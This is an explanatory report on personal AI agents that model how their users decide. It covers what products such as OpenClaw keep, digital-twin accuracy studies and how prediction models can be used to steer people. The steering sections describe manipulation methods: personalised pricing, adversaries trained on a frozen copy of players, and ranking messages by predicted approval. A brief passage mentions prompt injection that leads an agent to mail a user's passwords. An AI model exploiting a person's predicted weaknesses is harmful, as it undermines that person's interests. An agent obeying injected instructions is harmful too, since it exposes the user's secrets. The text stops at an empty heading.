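# Risks of Personal AI Agents That Model How Their Users Decide

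## What a personal agent's model of its user contains

A personal agent is an AI system that keeps information about one user over time and acts for that user with tools and accounts. It can read the user's mail, search shops, fill in forms and pay. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, it keeps working on a task for days and comes back to the user when it needs a decision. Well-known examples in late 2026 include OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can run on their own computers, and two commercial services, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. When OpenAI presented dots on September 29, 2026, Muse's app had already been downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*.

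A personal agent's user model is all the user-specific information it uses to make decisions for someone. A model good enough for the agent to choose on a person's behalf may also be good enough for someone else to work out how to deceive that person.

### Records, preferences and the way a person decides

Ines, an invented user, has a washing machine that breaks on a Tuesday. She asks her agent to replace it before her parents arrive on Saturday.

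The agent may hold records of what happened. Ines paid €540 for the old machine in 2017. She sent back a vacuum cleaner in March after using it for a week. She and her sister exchanged eleven messages about dishwashers, and her calendar shows the visit on Saturday. Anyone with access to her receipts, messages and calendar could check these facts.

The model may also contain a preference profile, a summary of what Ines likes: quiet appliances, front-loaders, evening deliveries, and avoiding the shop that once lost her parcel. The agent can use the profile to choose between two machines that are otherwise equal. The profile helps much less when her preferences conflict, such as when the quiet machine would arrive on Monday and the loud one on Friday.

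A decision-process model captures how Ines weighs price, risk, deadlines and other people's opinions. She pays about 15% more to avoid the risk of having to return something. One negative comment from her sister outweighs several hundred good reviews by strangers. She compares machines for days when she has a week to decide, but takes the first one that meets her minimum requirements when she has only two days left.

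On Wednesday a shop offers a quiet refurbished machine that is a third cheaper, with a one-year guarantee and delivery on Thursday. Ines has never bought anything refurbished, so neither the records nor the profile covers this case, but the decision-process model can still predict her choice. The guarantee covers most of the risk that bothers her and the deadline is close, so she would probably say yes, unless her sister has had trouble with refurbished goods. A good agent would ask Ines only about her sister's experience.

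Designers want this reach into new situations. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents that represent their users, argues that stored facts and preferences are a brittle basis for action because they never cover everything, preferences change with context, and people behave inconsistently. The paper also proposes scoring agents by AOI = U − λP, where U is the net value of the agent's work, P is the human effort of supervising it compared with the effort of doing the job by hand, and λ sets how heavily P is penalized. Each question to Ines raises P, so an agent that correctly guesses her answer scores higher than one that asks.

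Better prediction also requires more data. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit as an inequality, MI(S; A) ≤ MI(S; H), where S is the user's current state, including goals, commitments and deadlines; H is the history of what the agent has observed; A is the action it takes; and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The agent's action can reflect no more about Ines's situation than its observations contain. A more capable AI model makes better use of her order history, but it can't infer her parents' visit if nothing in that history points to it. Designers who want users to delegate more to the agent therefore have an ongoing reason to connect it to mail, calendars and wearable sensors.

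### Two proposals for a model of the decider

Wu and colleagues represent the user's identity as a pair, I = (z, K). K is a structured store of what the user knows and has experienced, and for Ines it would include most of the records. The other part, z, represents how the user thinks: their values, how they make decisions, and their attitude to risk.

Nobody can observe z directly, so the agent has to infer it from behaviour. Given a series of contexts x and what the user did in each, o, it looks for an identity that makes those actions likely. In the paper's notation, the agent chooses its policy π (the rule that turns a context into an action) together with I to maximise the average of log π(o | x, I), the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the user did. A constraint, C(π, I) ≤ ε, limits how inconsistent the identity may be across contexts, so the z that explains the washing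 machine must also fit Ines's choice of pension and her replies to her landlord. Another constraint, D ≤ δ, keeps the learned identity close to the real one while both change.

The paper names two properties such a model should have. Thought computability means that the user's decision process has a compact representation, from which the agent can simulate how the user would reason in different contexts. Intent predictability means that the agent can reliably anticipate what the user intends to do in a given context, without an instruction at every step. For Ines, the first would let the agent simulate her likely reasoning about the refurbished machine, and the second would let it predict that she would say yes.

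Wu and colleagues give no formula for C or D and train no such model. The objective has no term for Ines's welfare. It rewards correct prediction of what she does, including what she does badly. If she reliably panics two days before a deadline, a z that captures the panic scores better than one that leaves it out. The paper deals with her interests elsewhere, through limits on the agent's authority, checks before irreversible actions and insurance against losses.

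*Guardian Angels*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026), proposes a more drastic design in which each user has a digital twin, a model built to answer or act as that particular person would. Branwen objects that commercial chatbots run on frozen weights, meaning that the numbers a model acquires in training stay the same for every user. Personal details enter only as text placed before the question. Branwen argues that this space is too small for a lifetime of mail and reading, and that text placed there mostly helps a model find patterns it already learned and does little to teach it new ones. Corrections never reach the weights, so the time a user spends correcting the chatbot has no lasting effect.

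The proposed twin would instead train on its user continually. It begins as a general language model, chosen for the variety of what it can write, and trains on the person's archive of emails, chat logs and past sessions. It then uses "dynamic evaluation", an older technique in which the model keeps training on each new piece of text as it arrives, so that its weights keep shifting towards the user. Mixing in a small share of general data stops it from forgetting its other skills. Every command, answer and document goes into an append-only log, which the owner can use to rebuild the twin on a newer base model.

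The user's answers to questions matter as much as the archive. Branwen suggests running several differently trained copies of the twin to estimate its uncertainty, asking the user the most informative questions, and training on the answers. Branwen thinks passively recording daily life teaches the twin less, because most days are alike and few show how a person would act on an unusual one. Asking Ines whether she would buy a machine with a known fault at half price might reveal more about her than a year of grocery orders.

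Branwen expects that the user could hand far more work to the twin. Branwen also speculates that the twin might resist prompt injection, an attack in which hostile instructions are hidden in a web page or an email that the agent reads. A twin of Ines would have no reason to mail her passwords to a stranger, whereas a general assistant will do anything for anyone. An attacker could still disguise the request as something Ines would plausibly do. Continual training costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and Branwen advises designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month. The essay describes a planned prototype, trained on about a gigabyte of Branwen's own writing, but reports no results.

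Branwen conjectures in the essay that the main ways people differ, such as personality and moral values, may take only kilobits to describe. This concerns broad traits and may not hold for particular choices. If it is even roughly right, it matters for security, because a useful part of a decision-process model would fit in a short email, and deleting the much larger records it was built from would not delete the model.

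### Files, databases, embeddings and weights

The simplest way to store a user model is in a file that a person can read. OpenClaw keeps one called USER.md, which its *User model* documentation describes as a list of dated instructions to the agent. An entry for Ines might say "Prefer quiet appliances", and she can open the file to read or change it.

Databases hold more than text files, and software can search them faster. OpenClaw pairs its text files with an index in SQLite, which stores a database in a single file. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, each index entry is labeled with its source: the owner, the agent's own conclusions, outside material such as web pages, or the system itself.

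An embedding is a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of a passage. A person can't tell what the passage means by looking at the numbers, but software can use them to match "washer" with "laundry machine". OpenClaw uses embeddings as part of how it compares incoming messages with stored trigger phrases.

Fine-tuned weights are even harder to inspect. Under Branwen's proposal, the information about Ines would be stored in the AI model itself, either throughout a full personal copy or in a LoRA, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts a shared model. Neither would contain a line about deadlines that she could find and delete, so she would have to retrain the twin to correct it.

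Where this information is stored depends on the product. OpenClaw keeps its files in a workspace on the machine that runs the program, which may be the user's own computer. But the agent sends USER.md to its AI model at the start of each session, so if a company hosts that model, the text goes to the company's servers. A dot works on its own cloud computer, which is separate from the user's device unless the user connects them. A twin with its own weights needs a powerful server, and Branwen wants a server whose operator cannot read the twin.

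### What the agents on sale keep

OpenClaw deliberately keeps its user model small. The USER.md file holds stable preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects. Each entry must begin with a word such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer", because AI models tend to stop following preferences that are only mentioned somewhere in a long conversation and follow direct instructions more reliably. The documentation tells users not to turn the file into a dossier. By November 2026, OpenClaw had capped personal versions of the file at 4,000 characters, roughly two pages.

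The rest of the workspace is much bigger. It includes a file of lasting facts and decisions, daily notes, and transcripts of past sessions. A background process called dreaming condenses this material into the short files. OpenClaw lists "no hidden state" among its design principles, meaning that the model remembers only what the files contain. So the program stores no z. But the transcripts may show Ines hesitating over prices, quoting her sister and giving in on a Thursday night. When asked, a capable AI model that reads them can infer a good deal about how she decides. Whether an agent has only records or a decision-process model therefore depends on what it can infer as well as what it has written down.

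OpenAI says its dots present work "the way you would do it, sometimes before you even think to ask," according to the Indian Express. Dots learn from feedback, carry context from one channel to another, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a dot has no task, it does research in the background with read-only access to the connected apps.

Users reach their dots through ChatGPT, whose memory OpenAI describes in more detail. At first, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories and, according to OpenAI, added to it only on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Since April 2025, it has also curated memories in the background from the user's chat history. Its sources now include past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A summary page sorts the memories under headings such as work,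 hobbies, travel and education, as The Decoder reported, and users can correct entries there. These headings describe a profile of the user's preferences, with some biographical facts.

According to Meta's own page, which Wu and colleagues cite, Muse pursues ongoing goals through connected apps and a browser that stays open between tasks, and it asks permission before it sends a message or buys something. This description does not cover what Muse stores about its user.

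Open-source projects can be inspected more closely, and some go further towards modelling the person. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of twelve, including four assistants and four companions (agents meant as friends or partners). GAIA, an assistant, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence, so that its guesses are not treated as facts. Miru, a companion, stores impressions that the AI model forms, and its instructions tell the model to look for the user's emotional triggers and habits. The user never confirms these impressions, and they may be wrong. Deletion was often incomplete. GAIA keeps outdated facts beside the current ones, and Leon, another assistant, marks a record as deleted but erases it only after a retention period. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so these findings describe what the systems are set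 up to do.

Current products fall somewhat short of the proposals. In mid-2026, Branwen knew of no company that offered an acceptable version of the twin, and dismissed most memory features as snippets like "lives in San Francisco". Wu and colleagues, writing in November, judged existing methods insufficient for an agent that must preserve one identity across contexts, and noted that users of the new products still set the goals and approve the important steps. Products now on sale mainly keep records and preference profiles, and rely on a general AI model to fill in the rest. How well this predicts a given person has to be tested, but data about users is accumulating regardless.

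### Dual use

A decision-process model is dual-use because the same capability can serve Ines or someone working against her. Suppose the model records that with two days left, she takes the first machine that meets her minimum requirements. Her agent can use this to stop searching in time and book the delivery. A seller who had it could wait until Thursday and then show her an adequate machine at a poor price. Talebirad and colleagues give the example of a student who is drifting away from stated goals. A rich user model can help the student notice the drift, or it can be used to target advertising at it. They argue that the difference depends on who sets the objective and who controls the data. Records would expose Ines's past, and a preference profile would help a shop choose which product to show her, but a decision-process model would help it choose when and how to sell to her.

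Others can obtain a user model in several ways. A thief can copy the files, database or weights. A counterparty, meaning a person, company or agent that the user's agent deals with, can infer parts of the model from the offers the agent accepts and refuses. Police or an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it through a warrant, subpoena or court order. The platform provider, meaning the company that runs the agent, its underlying AI model or its storage, can read any data its servers handle unencrypted. It can also use the user model for its own advertising and pricing, or transfer it to a buyer when it sells the business.

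## How accurately such models predict one person's decisions

Ines's agent could predict that she would accept the refurbished washing machine, although she had never bought anything refurbished. That prediction is useful to her, or to a seller who obtains it, only if such models are usually right. Most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from surveys, because researchers can check a digital twin's answers against the real person's.

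### How researchers test a digital twin

Researchers ask someone a long list of questions, give an AI model some of the answers, and tell it to answer the rest as that person would. They then score how closely its answers match the person's, but the score means little without comparisons. Random guessing sets a floor, and a model given only demographics, such as age, income and political party, shows how accurate predictions based on a few general facts would be. Test-retest consistency, meaning how often people repeat their own earlier answers, is a practical ceiling, because people change their minds and misread questions.

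Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for such tests. In early 2025 they asked 2,058 American adults over 500 questions in four waves, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, and classic experiments on bias. Participants also said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The fourth wave repeated 88 questions from earlier waves.

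The researchers withheld the answers to those 88 questions and gave the rest, as plain text, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They scored each prediction as

accuracy = 1 − |a − p| / R,

where a is the person's answer, p is the twin's prediction and R is the range of the scale. If Ines answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. On a yes-or-no question it is either 100% or zero.

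The twins' average accuracy was 71.72%. The participants matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72% (the test-retest accuracy), and Toubia and colleagues put the twins at 87.67% of that level. This ratio is misleadingly high because random guessing scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of test-retest accuracy. The twins beat random guessing by 12.55 percentage points, a little over half of the participants' 22.55-point margin.

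### Average answers and individual differences

A model can also score well by predicting the typical answer for everyone. Suppose 300 people rate their interest in refurbished appliances from 1 to 7, and 100 answer 2, 100 answer 3 and 100 answer 4. A model that predicts 3 for everybody is off by two-thirds of a point on average. That is 11% of the scale's 6-point range, so the model's accuracy is 89%, even though it doesn't distinguish between any of these people.

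In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared AI models with a simpler method on Twin-2K-500 and three other datasets. The simpler method predicted that each person would give the other participants' average answer to every question. Although it used no information about the individual, it beat the AI models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The researchers then subtracted the average from both the real and the predicted answers, leaving only how each person differed from the rest. In Twin-2K-500, the AI models' predictions accounted for 5.28% of that variation.

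Some of the variation is noise that no model could predict. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions to estimate how much, and found that 61.2% of the variation was stable from one occasion to the next. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions and reflected little of a general tendency to give high or low answers. For example, Ines might be unusually wary of used appliances but relaxed about used cars. The twins recovered about a tenth of these stable, question-specific differences, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers to the same questions.

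The Columbia University group behind Twin-2K-500 found similar weakness when it invited the same people back for new studies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy and luxury goods to hiring algorithms and political news. For each outcome, the group calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' answers across participants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins tracked the differences between people perfectly, and zero that they did not track them at all. The average was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for twins given only demographic information. The full twins were 74.8% accurate and the demographic ones 74.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

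Peng and colleagues use an example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, one point off each time. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order. Someone deciding which of many customers to approach could use that order even if every individual prediction were wrong.

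The twins did, however, capture a little that was specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues paired each participant in the new studies with someone else's twin, the share of individual variation that the twins accounted for fell from 4.44% to almost nothing.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also found patterns in the errors. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the same AI model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The researchers call this insufficient individuation. They also found stereotyping, with the twins' answers closer to those of demographic twins than to those of the people they represented. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which the researchers call representation bias. What they call ideological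 bias includes a tendency for the twins' answers to express more trust in other people and more comfort with technology than the participants' answers did.

The remaining distortion, hyper-rationality, is the most relevant to manipulation. The twins' answers reflected knowledge that their humans lacked and avoided mistakes that their humans made. In one new experiment, people tended to stick with the default option and their twins did not. In a famous older version of the experiment, the twins also favored the default, probably because the AI model had been trained on the published result. A twin like this could pass a test of textbook biases and still fail to predict a mistake that its human would make in a shop.

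Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reached a similar conclusion with other AI models. Their twins matched the overall accuracy that Toubia and colleagues reported, at up to 72.0%. But most correlations on single questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. In one question, the choice was whether to take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 0.2% to 9.4% of twins, depending on which of five models the twins ran on.

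This distortion may shrink with better models. Most of the models Zhang and Ma tested reproduced between five and seven of the 16 biases in the human data, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. But reproducing a bias across a group is easier than identifying which members have it.

### What kind of information helps

The best-known twins were built from interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to about 1,000 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. In the original results, the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simile, a startup that grew out of the work, has since raised $100 million, according to Peng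 and colleagues.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, adding survey answers to the interviews and using stricter comparisons. The twins now chose exactly the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. That clearly beats the 59.3% scored by giving everyone the most common answer, whereas the twins that Ahn and colleagues examined did not clearly beat a guess that ignores the individual. The new twins also agreed with their own human more often than with a generic simulation (73% to 64%), which reverses the first distortion on these questions.

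| What the prediction uses | Toubia and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 59.17% | 62.9% | 35% |
| Nothing about the person | not tested | 73.4% | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | not tested | 74.6% | 60.4% |
| Full personal data | 71.72% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| The person's own earlier answers | 81.72% | not measured | 79.5% |

Scores in the first two columns include credit for near misses, while the third column counts only exact matches, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

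The newer AI model may explain part of the improvement. The personal data were also more closely related to the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions, and information from which it could be inferred for about four in ten more. Ahn and colleagues found the same dependence on closely related data in Twin-2K-500, where the twins captured far more of the differences between people on government policies than on other subjects. When Zhang and Ma predicted personality, a small set of relevant answers worked nearly as well as the whole record.

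The relevance of the data seems to matter more than the amount, so a thief might need only a small, relevant part of it. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

More personal detail did not improve predictions when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games for real payments, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the digital twins built from interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

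There is also little evidence so far that describing how someone decides improves predictions much beyond describing what they like. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) split the survey records of 100 Twin-2K-500 participants into background, preferences and decision procedure, which included patience, tolerance of uncertainty and likely biases. Adding preferences to the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Adding the decision procedure did not significantly raise overall accuracy, though in one comparison it helped slightly on questions about bias. With 100 people and two small AI models, the study could have missed a modest effect. Even so, it counts against assuming that a decision-process model built from questionnaires will predict better than a good preference profile.

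### Conversations, messages and purchases

A personal agent would learn from what its user does, but *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that the leading methods rely on data collected specially to build digital twins, and tests on ordinary personal histories are fewer and smaller.

*Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tried to predict what a person would do with their next remark. The researchers recorded over 1,000 hours of conversation from 14 people, who wore a smartwatch for seven to ten days. The system turned each person's transcripts into rules, such as "if an authority figure challenges this person, they tend to deflect, but not if a peer does", and based its predictions on them. Another AI model rated the predictions from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.597 with the person's own rules, 0.502 with the raw transcripts, and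 0.463 with only the current conversation.

The score was 0.460 with another participant's rules, so the gain came from knowing the individual. The gain also grew as recordings accumulated. These rules are close to a decision-process model, and they helped when the questionnaire version did not, perhaps because they came from behaviour in particular situations. But predicting that someone will deflect a question is easier than predicting what they will buy next month, and the sample was small, at 14 people.

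*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages, about 72,000 in total, to imitate the volunteer's replies. Strangers who had read a short profile often found the imitations more plausible than the real replies, but seven of the volunteer's friends picked the real ones most often. Fine-tuning on the messages captured the volunteer's style, while looking up relevant old messages worked better for opinions. The imitations improved with up to about eight years of history and then levelled off. The AI model was small by current standards, and the test measured how plausible the replies seemed, not how well the model predicted decisions.

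In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen, who has published an unusually large body of writing, reports that chatbots are "bad at imitating me". GPT-3, released in 2020, seemed to Branwen better at it than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro in 2026. Branwen blames post-training, the stage at which companies turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant, for forcing one personality onto everything the model writes. This would fit the finding that twins stay too close to their underlying model. But it is one writer's impression, mostly about style and ideas. Branwen also notes that OpenAI blocks requests to copy an author's style, so company policy may explain some of the failure.

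Fine-tuning could in principle overcome that pull, but its results so far have depended on what the training data contain. Park and colleagues raised a smaller model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test. Peng and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's old survey answers and tested it on new questions. Ahn and colleagues calculate that this model captured less than half as much of people's question-specific differences as the untuned model. Both studies trained one model on many people, whereas Branwen's proposed twin would learn continually from one person.

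Research on shopping has produced similar findings. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that prompting alone does not reproduce how real customers behave over a shopping session. The review of earlier work in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that training on observed behaviour can improve predictions of later actions. *ShopMind* (2026) describes how developers are already training simulators on real shopping sessions to predict a customer's next action.

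### From surveys to a personal agent

The surveys probably understate what an agent with years of data could do. Such an agent would often have a record of its user making the same kind of decision before, which is close to having an earlier answer to the same question. Earlier answers recovered nearly six times as much of people's question-specific differences as the twins did. A platform provider with many users could also learn from how others handled the same choice. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical method on other participants' answers to each question in Twin-2K-500. Using the same personal records as the AI model, this method accounted for 15.35% of individual variation, almost three times the AI model's share, so the records held more information about people than the AI model was using.

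Other findings suggest that survey scores overstate how well a twin would predict real choices. People spend no money when they say "I would buy this" in a survey, and the twins' advantage disappeared in games with real money. A person's circumstances may also differ between the survey and the real choice. Ines may answer a questionnaire calmly on a Sunday, then choose a washing machine on a Thursday night with her parents about to arrive. When Zhang and Ma told their twins the date and the events of different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the twins made little use of what was happening around the person.

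Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. If Ines's agent has seen her take the first adequate option before several deadlines, it can probably predict well that she will do so again. Its prediction about her first refurbished machine is much less certain, so asking her would be sensible. None of these studies tested how well a leading AI model predicts one person's later choices after being given years of that person's mail, purchases and calendar, so the accuracy of a mature personal agent can only be estimated.

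How accurate a model needs to be also depends on who is using it. An agent that spends its user's money has to predict that person's decisions correctly nearly every time. A company that makes offers to a million people can profit from a model that is wrong about most of them, as long as the additional sales earn more than the model costs to run.

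## How a model that predicts a person can be used to steer them

A decision-process model gives P(choice | situation, person), the probability that a person will make a given choice in a given situation. Ines's agent starts from the situation, the offer of the refurbished washing machine, and works out how likely she is to accept. It places the order if the probability is high enough.

The agent takes the situation s as given and looks for the choice c that maximizes P(c | s, Ines). An adversary, meaning anyone who uses the model against her, fixes c and searches for the s that maximizes the same probability. If the shop wants Ines to buy a machine that other customers keep refusing, for example, it can vary the price, the guarantee, the delivery date, the hour when the offer arrives and the review at the top of the page to find the combination most likely to make her buy it. The adversary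 needs no data about her beyond what the model already contains.

Steering means choosing what to show or offer a person to make a particular choice more likely. It can be harmless. If the search finds that a longer guarantee would persuade Ines to buy, the shop may give her one. Manipulation is steering that works by exploiting a person's weakness or hiding what the other side is doing, rather than by giving reasons the person would accept. The same search might find that Ines is most likely to buy at 11 p.m. on Thursday, if the offer appears below a fake comment written in her sister's style. If the shop maximizes only the probability of a sale, it will use whichever approach has the higher predicted probability, even if that approach is manipulative.

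Shops already test different offers on their customers, but a customer who received forty versions of one offer in a week would block the sender. With a model that predicts her decisions, the shop could test forty thousand versions overnight and send her only the one that scored best. Password thieves gain a similar advantage when they steal a website's password file, because they can test guesses on their own computers without being locked out after a few failed attempts.

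### What a rough estimate is worth

Price is the easiest part of an offer to calculate. Suppose a refurbished microwave is worth somewhere between €50 and €150 to a buyer, with every value in that range equally likely. The seller has no costs and names one price, and the buyer accepts if the price is no more than the microwave is worth to her.

At a price p between €50 and €150, the chance of a sale is (150 − p)/100, so the seller earns p(150 − p)/100 on average. The seller earns the most at a price of €75, when three in four buyers accept and average earnings are €56.25. The average buyer gains €28.13, counting value minus price for those who buy and zero for those who don't.

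Now suppose a model can place each buyer in a band €20 wide, from €50–70 up to €130–150. The seller's best price is the bottom of the band, because everyone in the band accepts it and a higher price would lose more from missed sales than it gained from the remaining ones. The five prices average €90, so the seller earns €90 per buyer on average and the average buyer keeps €10. A seller who knew each buyer's exact value would charge that amount, earn €100 on average and leave the buyer nothing.

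| What the seller knows | Price | Buyers who accept | Seller earns | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range, €50 to €150 | €75 | 75% | €56.25 | €28.13 |
| Above or below €100, right 70% of the time | about €61 or €100 | 78% | €60.80 | €23.79 |
| The right €20 band | €50, €70, €90, €110 or €130 | 100% | €90 | €10 |
| The exact value | the value itself | 100% | €100 | €0 |

An imperfect model can cause most of the harm that a perfect one would. Moving from no personal information to the €20 band costs the average buyer €18.13, and perfect knowledge would cost them only €10 more.

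The bands also produce more sales. At a single price of €75, a quarter of buyers go without a microwave that costs the seller nothing to supply. With the bands, everyone buys, and the combined gain to buyer and seller rises from €84.38 to €100. Buyers who value the microwave at less than €90 mostly do better, since they now pay €50 or €70. Those who value it more pay an extra €15 to €55.

A €20 band is still quite a good estimate. On the accuracy measure that researchers use for digital twins, guessing the middle of the right band would score 95%, while twins built from surveys scored between 72% and 75%. The second row of the table shows the results for a much weaker model, which predicts only whether the buyer's value is above or below €100 and is wrong three times in ten. With this model, the average buyer loses €4.34, less than a quarter of the loss from the bands. Across a million buyers,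 the seller would still earn about €4.5 million more than with a single price.

The example leaves out rival shops, buyers who become suspicious, and buyers who hold out for a lower price, all of which would limit what the seller could take.

### An adversary trained on a copy

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) carried out the whole procedure, from building a copy to testing the result on people. They trained a recurrent neural network on records of people playing simple games to predict each player's next move. This kind of program processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it.

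The researchers then froze this copy and used it to train a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or won, and it scored points when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps in some of the games, which would have been impractical with human players. After training, the researchers tested the adversary on people they recruited online.

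In one game, players chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever the square they chose carried a reward. The adversary assigned the rewards to make players prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 to each. The model of how people play was built from the choices of 484 people. When 157 new people played, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest.

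The adversary rewarded the target square early, until the player had settled on it. It then hid the other square's rewards by placing them on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back. For them, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

Another game tested self-control. Players saw 350 shapes, 90% of which were the same, and had to press the space bar for the common shape but not for the rare one. The adversary could change only the order. It spread the rare shapes through the game but put more near the end, when players in the original data made more mistakes. The 139 people who played this version made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 with a random order. Here the adversary received no information about the player's moves, so a model of people in general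 was enough to produce 23% more errors.

The last game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The researchers tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. They trained one adversary to earn as much as possible as trustee. It returned generous amounts early on, sometimes 75% when the investor had sent very little, then cut its repayments once the investments grew, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The researchers trained a second adversary, changing only the goal, to make both players' earnings equal. In games with 155 people, it left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than random repayment did.

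The copies were tiny networks, with ten units for the squares, eight for the space bar and three for the trust game (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). They modeled people in general and had no background information about anyone. In the squares and trust games, the adversary adapted to each player only through that player's moves so far.

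The copy had to resemble the people it stood for. Another adversary, trained against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, pushed that formula to the target 73.4% of the time, but it pushed the copy of human players there only 58.1% of the time.

Similar results are possible without a fitted copy. The squares game came from a contest that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched to compare mathematical models of choice with general principles from psychology. The winner was a program based on a principle, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They wrote it by hand on the assumption that people like regularity. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, and it suspended the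 pattern whenever the player tried the other square. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli and colleagues had achieved. The steering also lowered players' winnings. Those who split their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, and the rest won 24.6.

An adversary with one good idea about how people behave can therefore do as well as one with a model, at least in a game this simple. With a model, though, nobody needs to come up with the idea. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same general method in all three games, and it found a different weakness in the players each time.

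Some people are easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied the squares and space-bar games with even smaller networks. They found that a player's earlier behaviour predicted how far an adversary would move them (correlation −0.60). About 36% of players resisted, and these players had started with almost no preference either way. An adversary with access to past behaviour could therefore choose its targets in advance.

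### Choosing the message

Most attempts to influence people use words, and there are far more possible messages than anyone could try on a real person. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a digital twin could predict how effective a person would find a message. The study used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Some messages suggested a distraction from the craving, and others suggested accepting it and letting it pass. The smokers scored each message from 1 to 5 for its content, its help with cravings and its help with quitting.

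Each twin received a smoker's profile and seven of that smoker's rated messages, then predicted the ratings of the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating 49% of the time for content, 45% for cravings and 49% for quitting. AI models that had no earlier ratings from the smoker reached 39% at most, and conventional statistical methods reached 38%. Rating seven messages takes a few minutes, and those ratings noticeably improved the predictions.

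When Han and colleagues counted only whether the twin had correctly predicted a positive, neutral or negative reaction, the best scores were 75%, 66% and 70%. These scores somewhat overstate the twins' accuracy because they are the best results from several AI models and ways of instructing them. The smokers also gave few negative ratings, so a twin that leaned towards predicting approval would often be right.

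The researchers then used the predictions to select between 5 and 25 messages. The smokers' actual ratings of these messages were higher than their ratings of messages picked at random, and less than half a point below those of the best possible selection. This is a small version of the adversary's search, in which the situations are a list of messages and the desired reaction is approval. A cigarette company could rank advertisements for the same smokers in the same way. However, the researchers did not send the smokers the selected messages to see whether they smoked less, and people can approve of a message without acting on it.

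### Where the copy and the person part ways

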